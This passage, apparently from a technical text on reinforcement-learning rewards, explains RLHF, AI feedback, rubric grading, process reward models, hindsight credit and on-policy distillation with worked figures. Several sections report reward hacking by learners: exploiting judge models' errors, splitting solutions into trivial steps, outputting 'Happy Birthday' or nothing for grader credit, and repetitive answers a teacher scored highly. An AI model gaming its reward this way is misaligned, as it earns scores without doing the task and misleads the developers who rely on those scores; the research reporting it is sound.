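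Smaller searches can be enough for easier tasks. One method in the benchmark study trained only about a tenth as much as the others and did worse, but by less than the researchers expected. In a separate test, Eureka wrote 16 programs per search, either all at once or over several rounds of revision. The choice made little difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks, but revision helped on three of the harder ones.

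Human time is harder to count because these studies do not report how long people spent on their rewards. The closest figure comes from Booth and colleagues, who gave people about an hour to choose four numbers, and more than half of the people got them wrong. A model saves some of this work, but someone still has to describe the task, make the right variables available and check the result. The benchmark researchers found inaccurate task descriptions and camera angles that hid whether the robot had succeeded. The vision-language judge had scored the obscured videos anyway, and people found the problem only when they looked at the videos themselves.

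A hand-written reward, or no shaping at all, is the better choice when the existing reward already teaches the task, as in FourRooms and Hopper. It also makes sense when the useful steps are obvious, as in DoorKey-8×8, or when training runs are slow or risky. On a physical robot, 40 trial runs could take weeks and damage the machine.

Model-written rewards are most useful when a fast simulator is available, success is easy to test, and the task has many steps or variables that a person would struggle to balance. They also make more sense for someone who needs rewards for dozens of tasks, since a search can run overnight without supervision. For a single task, the computing time may cost more than the designer's time it saves.

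Ma and colleagues' results suggest giving the model a human-written reward as a starting point when a usable one exists. Their humanoid experiment also supports having a person watch the learner and comment between revisions. They showed 20 people videos of a humanoid trained with these comments and one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, even though it ran a little slower.

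## How does a model trained on judgements score a learner?

People can often tell which of two results is better without being able to write a formula for the difference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the learner uses the network's scores as rewards. Developers use this method mainly for language models, where the outputs are answers to a prompt.

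### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records only which answer someone preferred, whereas the learner needs a number for each answer. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s, connects the two. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x,y), and that the chance of someone preferring one answer depends on the difference between the scores:

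P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

To fit the reward model, the training algorithm adjusts its parameters φ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. This means minimising

L(φ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l))]

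where y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l is the other one. Suppose the network currently gives two answers scores of 2 and 1. If the person preferred the first answer, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap with a force of 0.27. If the person preferred the second, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a force of 0.73. When people choose the first answer in 73 of 100 such comparisons, the two forces balance and the gap stays at 1.

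Only the difference between scores affects how well they fit the raters' choices, so 102 and 101 would fit as well as 2 and 1, and a score has no meaning by itself. This is not a problem in GRPO, which subtracts the average score of the answers to each prompt. A more serious limitation is that the formula gives each answer the same score for all raters. If half the raters like short answers and half like long ones, the reward model will learn that length hardly matters, which is wrong for both groups.

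### The penalty for drifting

The reward model learns from a fixed collection of answers. As the learner changes, it may start to write answers unlike any in that collection, and the scores become less reliable. RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, give the learner's objective as

J(θ) = E[(1 − β) r_φ(x,y) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_start)]

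The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, measures how far the learner's policy π_θ is from the starting policy π_start. It is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_start(y|x)) over the learner's answers, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start contributes log 10, or about 2.3. With β = 0.05, the value used in the paper, the penalty for that answer is about 0.12.

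The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp((1 − β)r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 when β = 0.5. When β = 0.05, the exponent is 19 and the factor is about 180 million. Training normally stops long before that point, but a small β still leaves the learner a lot of room to pursue the score. The penalty also applies to every change, good or bad, so it can slow the learner's exploitation of the reward model's mistakes but can't correct those mistakes.

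### Imitating people and replacing them

"Feedback" can mean three arrangements, which can go wrong in different ways. A person can judge the learner's own attempts throughout training. The judgements then always concern its current behaviour, but the learner can train only as fast as the person can judge. In RLHF, people judge a batch of examples, and a reward model trained to imitate their judgements scores the learner from then on. Errors in its scores can come from the people's judgements or from the model's imitation of them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a general language model does the judging, and people only write its instructions.

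*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. Collecting more labels from the model gives a better estimate of its preferences but does not bring those preferences closer to people's.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced AI feedback in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which uses a list of written principles, called a constitution, to train a model in two stages. In the first stage, a language model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and the researchers train a reward model on its choices. These AI labels covered only harmlessness, while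 people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Lee, Phatale and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues did not directly compare AI labels with human ones.

### Do AI labels work as well as human labels?

Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran that test. They used PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023, to label collections of answer pairs that people had already labelled. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and one learner with each reward model. The learners and reward models all used the smallest version of PaLM 2.

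For each pair of answers, the labelling model first explained its reasoning. The researchers then recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the better answer, so a label could be 60% to 40% instead of a simple choice. They did this twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the results, because the model chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs. The smallest PaLM 2 model did so for 56%.

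Finally, people ranked the learners' outputs without ties. The table shows how often they preferred the first system in each comparison.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against no reinforcement learning | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against no reinforcement learning | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

On the first two tasks, the differences between AI and human labels were not statistically significant. On the third, avoiding harmful answers, raters judged 88% of the model's answers harmless when it was trained with AI labels, compared with 76% with human labels and 64% without reinforcement learning.

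Some of the improvement on summaries came from length, because both trained learners wrote longer summaries than the starting model and people tend to prefer longer ones. After a statistical correction for length, their win rates against the starting model fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%, but the learners trained on AI and human labels still had similar results. The researchers also used a language model's verdicts to help choose the final version of each learner, which may have slightly favoured the one trained on AI labels.

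With its best prompt, the labelling model agreed with the human choice on 78% of the summary pairs where the human rater was very confident. An earlier study had found that people agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs, but the confident pairs are probably easier, so the comparison does not show that the model predicts a person's choice better than another person would. The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices than those trained on human labels, although the learners trained with them did just as well.

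The main advantage of the AI labels was cost. The researchers estimated $0.06 per comparison for GPT-4 and $0.67 for a human annotation service, both at 2023 prices. At those rates, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary collection would cost about $5,500 with GPT-4 and $62,000 with the human service. Adding the AI labels to the human ones brought no further improvement.

### Scoring without a reward model

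The same paper tested a more direct method, in which the judge model rates each of the learner's answers from 1 to 10 during training. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. If it gives 7 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, the score is 7.5. The judge scores the learner's current answers itself, so there is no reward model to go out of date. With the same small model as judge for both methods, people preferred summaries from the learner trained on direct scores to those from the learner trained with a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after the correction for length.

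Ratings give a learner little to work with, though, when answers to the same prompt get nearly the same score. *Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes a small project that trained a language model to write programs that draw watercolour flowers. Judge models rated each picture from 0 to 10 on qualities such as technique and depth. The ratings clustered near zero, and the five judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.95, so they were mostly measuring the same thing. The learner settled on a flat, clip-art flower and stopped improving.

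Narreddi then rated 1,664 pictures by hand and used some of them as references. A judge compared each new picture with two references, and the reward depended mainly on how many of these comparisons the new picture won. The next run reached the old run's highest reward three times faster and kept rising, but the reward curves are not comparable because the two runs used different reward formulas. Other parts of the reward also changed between the runs. Narreddi's observation that the old pictures all looked alike is better evidence that the original ratings were a problem.

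### Grading against a rubric

Another way to make ratings more informative is to give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer as a guide. A judge model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

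r(x,y) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ(x,y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake.

Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is to tell the person to seek emergency care. The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that meets every criterion except the optional one scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. An answer that meets every criterion except the essential one still scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, because the other criteria together outweigh it. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating without using fixed weights. This version did better overall, but a person can't see how the judge weighed the criteria.

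In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model on 3,500 health questions with different rewards, then tested it on 1,000 others using rubrics that doctors had written.

| Training signal | Test score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without a reward | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
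| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added about 4 more. Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, but only when the model had the reference answer. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, did worse in the paper's main experiments because it missed what mattered in each question.

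The health test favoured rubrics because it also used them. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge rates highly. A multiple-choice science test avoids most of this problem. On that test, rubrics gave a relative improvement of up to 7% over the judge's rating alone, compared with up to 31% on the health test.

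Judging has become cheap enough to do for every answer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that using Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. Each step had 32 prompts with 8 answers each, so judging all 12,800 answers cost about a tenth of a cent per answer. Smaller judges cost less but may not follow a rubric reliably. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore trains the judge first, rewarding it for matching the median verdict of several stronger models.

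### Scoring videos of robots

Vision-language models can apply the same idea to robots, where a reward program often lacks exact positions and contact forces. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 examples of real robots at work. Each model received an instruction and a video, and graded the result from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). People had checked the reference grades.

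GPT-5 was wrong by 0.81 grades on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. GPT-5's average error ranged from 0.28 on one group of videos to 1.37 on another, so the overall average is a poor predictor of how well a model will judge a particular robot. Newer models may do better.

The researchers also trained two scoring models of their own. Most public robot videos show successes, so they created examples of failure in two ways. In some cases they kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction "clean the pot on the stove". In others they cut the video off before the robot finished the task. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models. Training the smaller model without the created failures raised its error from 0.85 to 1.45.

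They then used three kinds of reward to train a real robot arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. A person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the models graded each attempt from 1 to 5. The table shows success rates over 20 trials after training.

| Source of reward | Toy monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
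| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The trained scorer did much better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robots, and worse than the person. With only 20 trials, the difference between 50% and 75% is 10 successes versus 15, which could be due to chance. Still, the person's reward led to the best result on both tasks.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) reports a similar advantage for specialised training. Its video model estimates progress throughout an attempt, and robots learned 24 new tasks with these estimates as their only reward. When general models such as GPT-5 supplied the reward, the robots often learned to exploit the models' perceptual errors.

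### What developers use in 2026

According to their technical reports, several developers of open-weight models combine reward methods and choose among them based on how easy the answer is to check.

| Model | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and test cases | The learner grades answers against rubrics |
| GLM-5 | Judge models or automatic tests that mark answers right or wrong | Rules, reward models and judge models together |
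| Step 3.5 Flash | Rules for logic and code, and a model that checks answers in science and mathematics | A judge model compares each answer with a fixed reference |

DeepSeek no longer trains a separate reward model on human comparisons (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Instead, the same network writes the answers and judges them, and reinforcement learning improves both abilities. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human annotations and gives robust scores. But a model that misses a mistake when writing an answer may also miss it when grading, so the method depends on judging being easier than writing.

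*GLM-5* (2026) still uses a reward model alongside judge models. The reward model is efficient to train with and its scores vary less, but the developers found judge models harder to exploit. They also gave the learner human experts' answers as examples of style, since training on model-written text alone tends to make answers wordy and formulaic. For mathematics, science and code, they removed the drift penalty to speed up learning.

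Companies with the strongest closed models publish less detail. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that training after the initial stage aimed at the values in Claude's constitution. The company also pays crowd workers to choose between answers, so it still uses human comparisons as well as written principles.

### Comparing the four kinds of scorer

| Scorer | Cost | Consistency | Range of tasks | Main source of error |
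|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Almost nothing per answer | The same answer always gets the same score | Tasks with a clear test | A rule that is wrong or incomplete |
| Human raters | About $0.67 per comparison in 2023 | 73–77% agreement on summaries | Anything a person can assess | Disagreement, and preferences for features such as length |
| Reward model | Human or AI labels at the start, then little per answer | The same answer gets the same score | Outputs similar to its training examples | Flaws in the labels, and unfamiliar outputs |
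| Judge model | About $0.06 per comparison in 2023, and a tenth of a cent per answer in *Autorubric* | Can change with the order of the answers or from run to run | Anything that instructions can describe and the model can perceive | The model's own biases, and missing criteria |

The costs are for different tasks and years, so only the large differences mean much. A reward model's labels are a one-time cost, but a judge model adds a cost for every answer, so a reward model may still be cheaper for a long training run.

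### When a rule is still better

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can compare the learner's final answer with the correct one. Gunjal and colleagues note that this is a rubric with a single criterion. Checking it takes no judgement, so a confident tone or a longer explanation can't raise the score. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek chose such rules for its R1 reasoning model in 2025 because it had found a neural reward model vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

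A rule can reject a correct answer it doesn't recognise. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that replacing a standard rule-based mathematics checker with a model improved results on science and mathematics tasks by 2.0% on average, over 450 training steps. A rule that checks only the final answer also gives full marks for a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work that penalises such reasoning. It also cites a study in which combining rules for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

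Developers can also combine rules with a judge model on the same task. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how software environments will respond to an agent's actions. A judge model grades each prediction on five qualities, and for some of the data a rule-based program also checks whether the prediction is correct. The developers combine the judge's grades and the program's checks in a ratio of nine to one, and report that the checks reduce reward hacking despite their small share.

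Another option is to create more tasks that a rule can check. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an automated process that produces tasks with solutions and rewards. DeepSeek kept its training algorithm unchanged and attributes nearly all of the model's gains to the scale, variety and checkability of these tasks and environments. The report does not separate the effects of the three, so the gain from checkability alone is unknown.

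## How can a teacher score single steps?

A score for a whole attempt doesn't show which actions helped. Working that out is the credit-assignment problem, and it gets harder as attempts get longer.

Suppose a language model solves a problem in ten steps. The first six are right, the seventh contains an arithmetic error, and the last three reason correctly from the wrong number. The final answer is wrong, so the attempt scores 0. If two of the eight attempts in its group succeeded, GRPO gives every token in this attempt an advantage of about −0.6. Training therefore discourages the nine sound steps as strongly as the error. Rubrics have the same problem when a judge's scores are combined into one number, as *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. Wrong steps also get credit whenever the attempt succeeds.

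With enough attempts, the error still stands out because it appears more often in failures than in successes. Step scores can reveal it sooner. A teacher can grade each step in isolation, look back over the finished attempt, or compare the learner's choices with its own.

### Process reward models

A process reward model is a network trained to grade each step of a solution. Researchers first developed such models for mathematics in 2022 and 2023. People labelled 800,000 steps in solutions to 12,000 problems to create PRM800K, the most widely used dataset, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025).

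*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a cheaper method for problems with known answers. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. In the ten-step example, six of eight continuations might succeed after step 6, but only one of eight after step 7.

These labels measure the chance of eventual success, whereas human labels usually record whether a step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also uses correctness but records only the position of the first error, because it is unclear whether later steps that build on that error, like steps 8 to 10, count as correct.

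Rahman and colleagues labeled the steps of solutions without using people or known answers. They had a language model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on each step. Graders trained on these labels were slightly better at finding errors than graders trained on labels from a checker that was given the answer (67.5 against 66.4 on a standard test). When given the answer, the checker tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't.

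#### Turning grades into an update

The learning algorithm still has to combine the grades, and the usual method, adding them up, works badly. Suppose the grader gives 0.6 to each sound step in the example and −0.8 to the error. Without discounting, the first step has a return of 9 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 4.6. The error has a return of −0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 1.0, which is positive because three steps with positive grades follow it.

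*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest grade instead of the sum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets −0.8, and the later steps get 0. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training on summed grades collapsed after 25 updates. Training on the lowest grade reached the same accuracy as training on answer checks in about 30% as many updates.

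| Reward | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% |
| Answer checks | 48.3% |
| Step grades | 49.3% |
| Step grades, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Most of the last row's advantage comes from one test, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5%, against 60% for answer checks alone. But the combination also did best with two other starting models. The results come from the best saved version of each learner, which matters because training on step grades alone eventually went wrong in every experiment. In one run, the grades kept rising after update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

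Using the lowest grade penalizes the six sound steps before the error as much as the error itself. Rahman and colleagues tried keeping the attempt's overall advantage only for steps whose grade agrees with it. In the example, the error keeps its −0.6 and the other nine steps get 0, provided the grader judges them correctly. Their method raised average accuracy on three tests to 44.0%, from 41.1% when the same grader's overall verdict applied to every step. Checking answers against the known solution gave 38%.

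Researchers remain divided on process reward models. DeepSeek listed them among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 report on R1, as Cheng and colleagues note. *VeriGate* (2026) still advises against using them as the main reward, because learners can exploit their systematic errors. The two studies above had better results, but only with small models on mathematics.

### Scoring with hindsight

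An action may look useless until later events show what it was for. Hindsight credit assignment, a 2019 method, compares how likely the policy was to take an action in a given state with how likely it is to have taken that action given what happened later. Suppose an agent in a kitchen goes to the microwave 20% of the time overall, but 80% of the time in attempts that end with a heated mug. The ratio is 4, so the later reward counts four times as much towards that action. An action that makes no difference has a ratio of 1. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adapts the method to language models.

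The original method trains a separate model to estimate the second probability. The 2026 version shows the language model the outcome and has it make the estimate. Other methods estimate what would have happened without the action. One of them, C3, replaces the action with a default one and subtracts the estimated reward for the altered attempt from the real reward. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a language model usually has to guess how the altered attempt would have gone, because nobody reruns it in the environment.

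### Can a model that acts badly teach well?

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested hindsight scores from a decision model, which answers a question with a choice or a probability instead of text. They used JEV, a closed model from TypeSafe AI, and kept it fixed. The learners were Qwen2.5 language models in two text environments: ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks, and WebShop, where it buys a product that matches a description.

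JEV was poor at ALFWorld itself, completing 42.9% of the tasks and only 14.7% of those with a required order, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table. The researchers examined 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination with an object it still had to heat, cool or clean. JEV gave a probability of 63.8% to putting the object down and 14.6% to actions towards the required step. When the researchers removed the placement from the goal, the probability of actions towards the required step rose to 77.6%. JEV could identify the required step, but it gave more probability to the easier placement when the goal included both.

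#### Two questions and two contexts

JEV then scored actions in recorded attempts, using either the attempt up to the action or the whole attempt. It judged either how likely the agent was to complete the task after the action or whether the action had made a useful contribution.

In one attempt, the agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out, heated it and put it back. On the contribution question, JEV scored opening the microwave at 0.20 when given only the attempt so far, and at 0.76 when given the whole attempt. The score for putting the cold mug away fell from 0.79 to 0.60, but this was still higher than the 0.50 for going to the microwave, so hindsight reduced JEV's error without removing it.

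The choice of question also mattered. Once the whole attempt is visible, the question about success has nearly the same answer for every action. With that question, JEV scored actions that achieved a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing, compared with 0.36 higher with the contribution question.

#### Training on the scores

To train a learner, Liu and colleagues added JEV's score sₜ for each action to the usual advantage from the outcome:

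Aₜ = Aₜ(outcome) + 0.5(sₜ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score of all actions in a group of eight attempts. If s̄ is 0.5, opening the microwave, scored 0.76, gains 0.13 in advantage, and looking around again, scored 0.23, loses about 0.14. When all eight attempts get the same outcome reward, the outcome term is zero and only these scores guide the learner. The teacher can shift an advantage by at most 0.5, so a clear success or failure still outweighs the teacher's score.

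The table gives success rates for the learner with 1.5 billion parameters.

| What JEV saw | What JEV was asked about | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Outcome reward only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Attempt so far | Chance of success | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Attempt so far | Contribution | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole attempt | Chance of success | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole attempt | Contribution | 82.9% | 71.4% |

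The combination that judged recorded actions best also produced the best learners. With its scores, a 7-billion-parameter learner reached 83.8% on ALFWorld and 73.6% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% without them. The small learner with a teacher beat the large learner without one. JEV's scores cost between $22 and $30 per training run.

The results without a teacher come from an earlier paper, so small differences in setup may affect the comparison. The four combinations are easier to compare because the researchers trained them all the same way. They tested each learner three times, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

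On ALFWorld, the small learner completed 82.9% of tasks, almost twice as many as its teacher, JEV. On tasks with a required order, it completed 86.8%, compared with JEV's 14.7%. Learners trained on the outcome reward alone already completed 72.8% of tasks overall, so most of this lead does not come from JEV. Still, the result shows that a teacher can improve a learner on tasks the teacher itself usually fails, probably because judging an action afterwards is easier than foreseeing its consequences.

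### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation turns a language model into a teacher without asking it for a grade. The learner writes an answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. The reward for token yₜ is

Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ|hₜ) − log π_θ(yₜ|hₜ)

where hₜ is all the text before the token, π_T is the teacher's policy and π_θ is the learner's. The reward is positive if the token is more likely under the teacher's policy than under the learner's.

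*On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an example of how a teacher's token probabilities assign credit. The learner is asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalise the tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it follows predictably from the text before it.

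#### The link to the KL divergence

At a single position, let v stand for a possible next token and let r(v) = log(π_θ(v)/π_T(v)), the reward with its sign reversed. The reverse KL divergence from the learner to the teacher is

D = Σᵥ π_θ(v) r(v)

The learner's average reward is therefore −D. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) shows why training on this reward also reduces D. The product rule gives

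∇D = Σᵥ r(v) ∇π_θ(v) + Σᵥ π_θ(v) ∇r(v)

The teacher is fixed, so ∇r(v) = ∇log π_θ(v), and π_θ(v) ∇log π_θ(v) = ∇π_θ(v). The second sum is then the gradient of the total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. Rewriting the first sum with the same identity leaves

∇D = E[r(v) ∇log π_θ(v)]

Since A = −r, a step down this gradient is the policy-gradient update with A as the advantage. The drift penalty in RLHF uses the same kind of divergence, measured from the starting policy instead of a teacher.

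Suppose only two tokens are possible. The learner gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The first token earns log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10 and the second earns log(0.8/0.4) = 0.69. The average reward is 0.6 × (−1.10) + 0.4 × 0.69 = −0.38, so the divergence is 0.38. If the learner's probability for the first token is σ(θ), the average update is

0.6 × (−1.10) × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.69 × (−0.6) = −0.43

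With a step size of 1, the probability of the first token falls from 0.60 to 0.49. Once it reaches 0.2, both rewards are zero and learning stops.

#### Speed and use

A reward on every token can make learning much faster. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning and then used it to teach the model it had started from. The learner caught up with its teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer updates than reinforcement learning had taken, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. These figures don't include training the teacher, so the saving is greatest when a good teacher already exists. The company also cites a comparison by the Qwen team, in which distillation reached 74.4% on a mathematics test after 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920.

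*DeepSeek-V4* uses distillation to combine several specialist models into one. Its developers compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary, because estimates from single sampled tokens are noisy and often make training unstable. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) simplifies the reward instead, giving +1 if the teacher's probability for the token is higher than the learner's and −1 if it is lower.

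### Risks of scoring every step

#### Credit for steps that look useful

Step scores let a learner earn reward without finishing the task, like the bonus for picking up the key. In one of Rahman and colleagues' experiments, 40% of the reward was the fraction of steps that the grader marked correct. A wrong solution with one good step and one bad one gets 0.2 from this part of the reward. If the learner splits the good step into 19 trivial ones, the score rises to 0.38. Learners did start breaking simple operations into many small steps. Under another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into one step.

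Cheng and colleagues saw learners write long preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. Others wrote only "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the grader rewarded this because it scored each step without taking into account that no solution followed. Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to add steps if there is also a task reward.

#### Errors over many scores

A teacher that grades more steps also has more chances to be wrong. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves, and their majority-vote labels matched their own on 89% of them. At that rate, a ten-step solution would have a 69% chance of containing at least one wrong label if errors were independent. Random errors partly cancel over many attempts, but systematic ones don't. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) gives an example in which a process reward model scored a step at 0.973 although the step required x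 to be both at least 5 and at most −5.

Step scores can be unreliable even without a learned grader. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that compares the results of different actions taken from the same state. With few attempts, the method gave too much credit to a rare action that happened to precede a success. The paper's correction shrinks estimates that rest on few examples.

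#### The limits of imitation

A learner rewarded only for matching its teacher gets no reward for improving on it. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, trained a small model on competition mathematics with a teacher that scored 39.3%. The learner improved from 20.9% to 37.1%. But the original model, given up to 1,024 attempts per problem, could solve every problem that the trained learner could. Distillation had made correct answers easier to produce without extending what the model could do. The teacher came from the same original model, so a teacher with different knowledge might add more.

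Distillation can also narrow the learner's behaviour. If the teacher uses two methods equally often, a learner that always uses one of them has a reverse KL divergence of only log 2, or 0.69. The forward divergence, which averages over the teacher's choices, would be infinite. In one comparison in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), reverse KL gave 42.65% accuracy and forward KL gave 34.31%, but reverse KL made the learner's answers less varied, which hindered exploration in later reinforcement learning.

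Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL reward "unhackable", because a low divergence always means that the teacher would have been likely to behave the same way. Cui and colleagues found that a low divergence doesn't guarantee good answers. With a different teacher and learner, 99.4% of the trained learner's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers hit the limit, but it gave its highest scores to the learner's long, repetitive answers, probably because repeated text is easy to predict once it has started. Training only on answers that finished within the limit raised accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%.

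#### When the speed is worth it

Faster learning is most valuable early on, when whole attempts rarely succeed and the outcome reward gives little guidance. Hindsight methods may be less useful at this stage if they need successful attempts to compare with, as *TRCA* (2026) notes. Neither JEV's scores nor distillation needs successful attempts, but *Guide, Then Let Go* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that distillation became harmful once the learner had overtaken its teacher.

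Keeping the outcome reward limits the damage from bad step scores and gives the learner an incentive to surpass its teacher, as JEV's learners did. Cheng and colleagues needed answer checks on only a tenth of their problems to keep training stable. If nobody can check the outcome, a learner whose step scores rise quickly may be getting better only at earning high scores, without improving at the task.

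## Is the most accurate teacher the best one?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still teach extremely slowly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, but a policy-gradient learner depends on those distances.

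### Accuracy and reward variance

Let r(x,y) be the teacher's score for answer y to prompt x, and R(x,y) the task reward. Accuracy is the probability that the two agree about a pair of answers:

P[sign(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) = sign(R(x,y) − R(x,y′))]

The result depends on where the pairs of answers come from. On-policy accuracy is measured on answers sampled from the learner, and off-policy accuracy on answers from other sources, which most benchmarks use.

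Reward variance measures how widely the teacher's scores differ across the answers the learner is likely to write:

Var = E[(r(x,y) − r̄(x))²] = ½ E[(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))²]

Here r̄(x) is the average score, and y and y′ are two independent answers from the learner. An answer the learner almost never writes has little effect on the variance unless its score is extreme. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so comparing teachers makes sense only when their scores are on a common scale.

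### Why flat scores slow learning

For whole answers, the policy gradient introduced earlier becomes

∇J = E[(r(x,y) − r̄(x)) ∇log π(y|x)]

If every likely answer scores close to the average, every term is small. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this into a limit on the gradient's length:

‖∇J‖ ≤ √Var × √E‖∇log π(y|x)‖²

A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues showed that it can't, because low variance also makes the higher derivatives small. Their theorem gives a minimum for the training time t that the learner needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount:

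t ≥ c × V^(−1/3)

V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The factor c depends on the size of the improvement, the drift penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. The bound holds for the task reward as well as the teacher's own reward. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The theorem sets only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

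### An example with three answers

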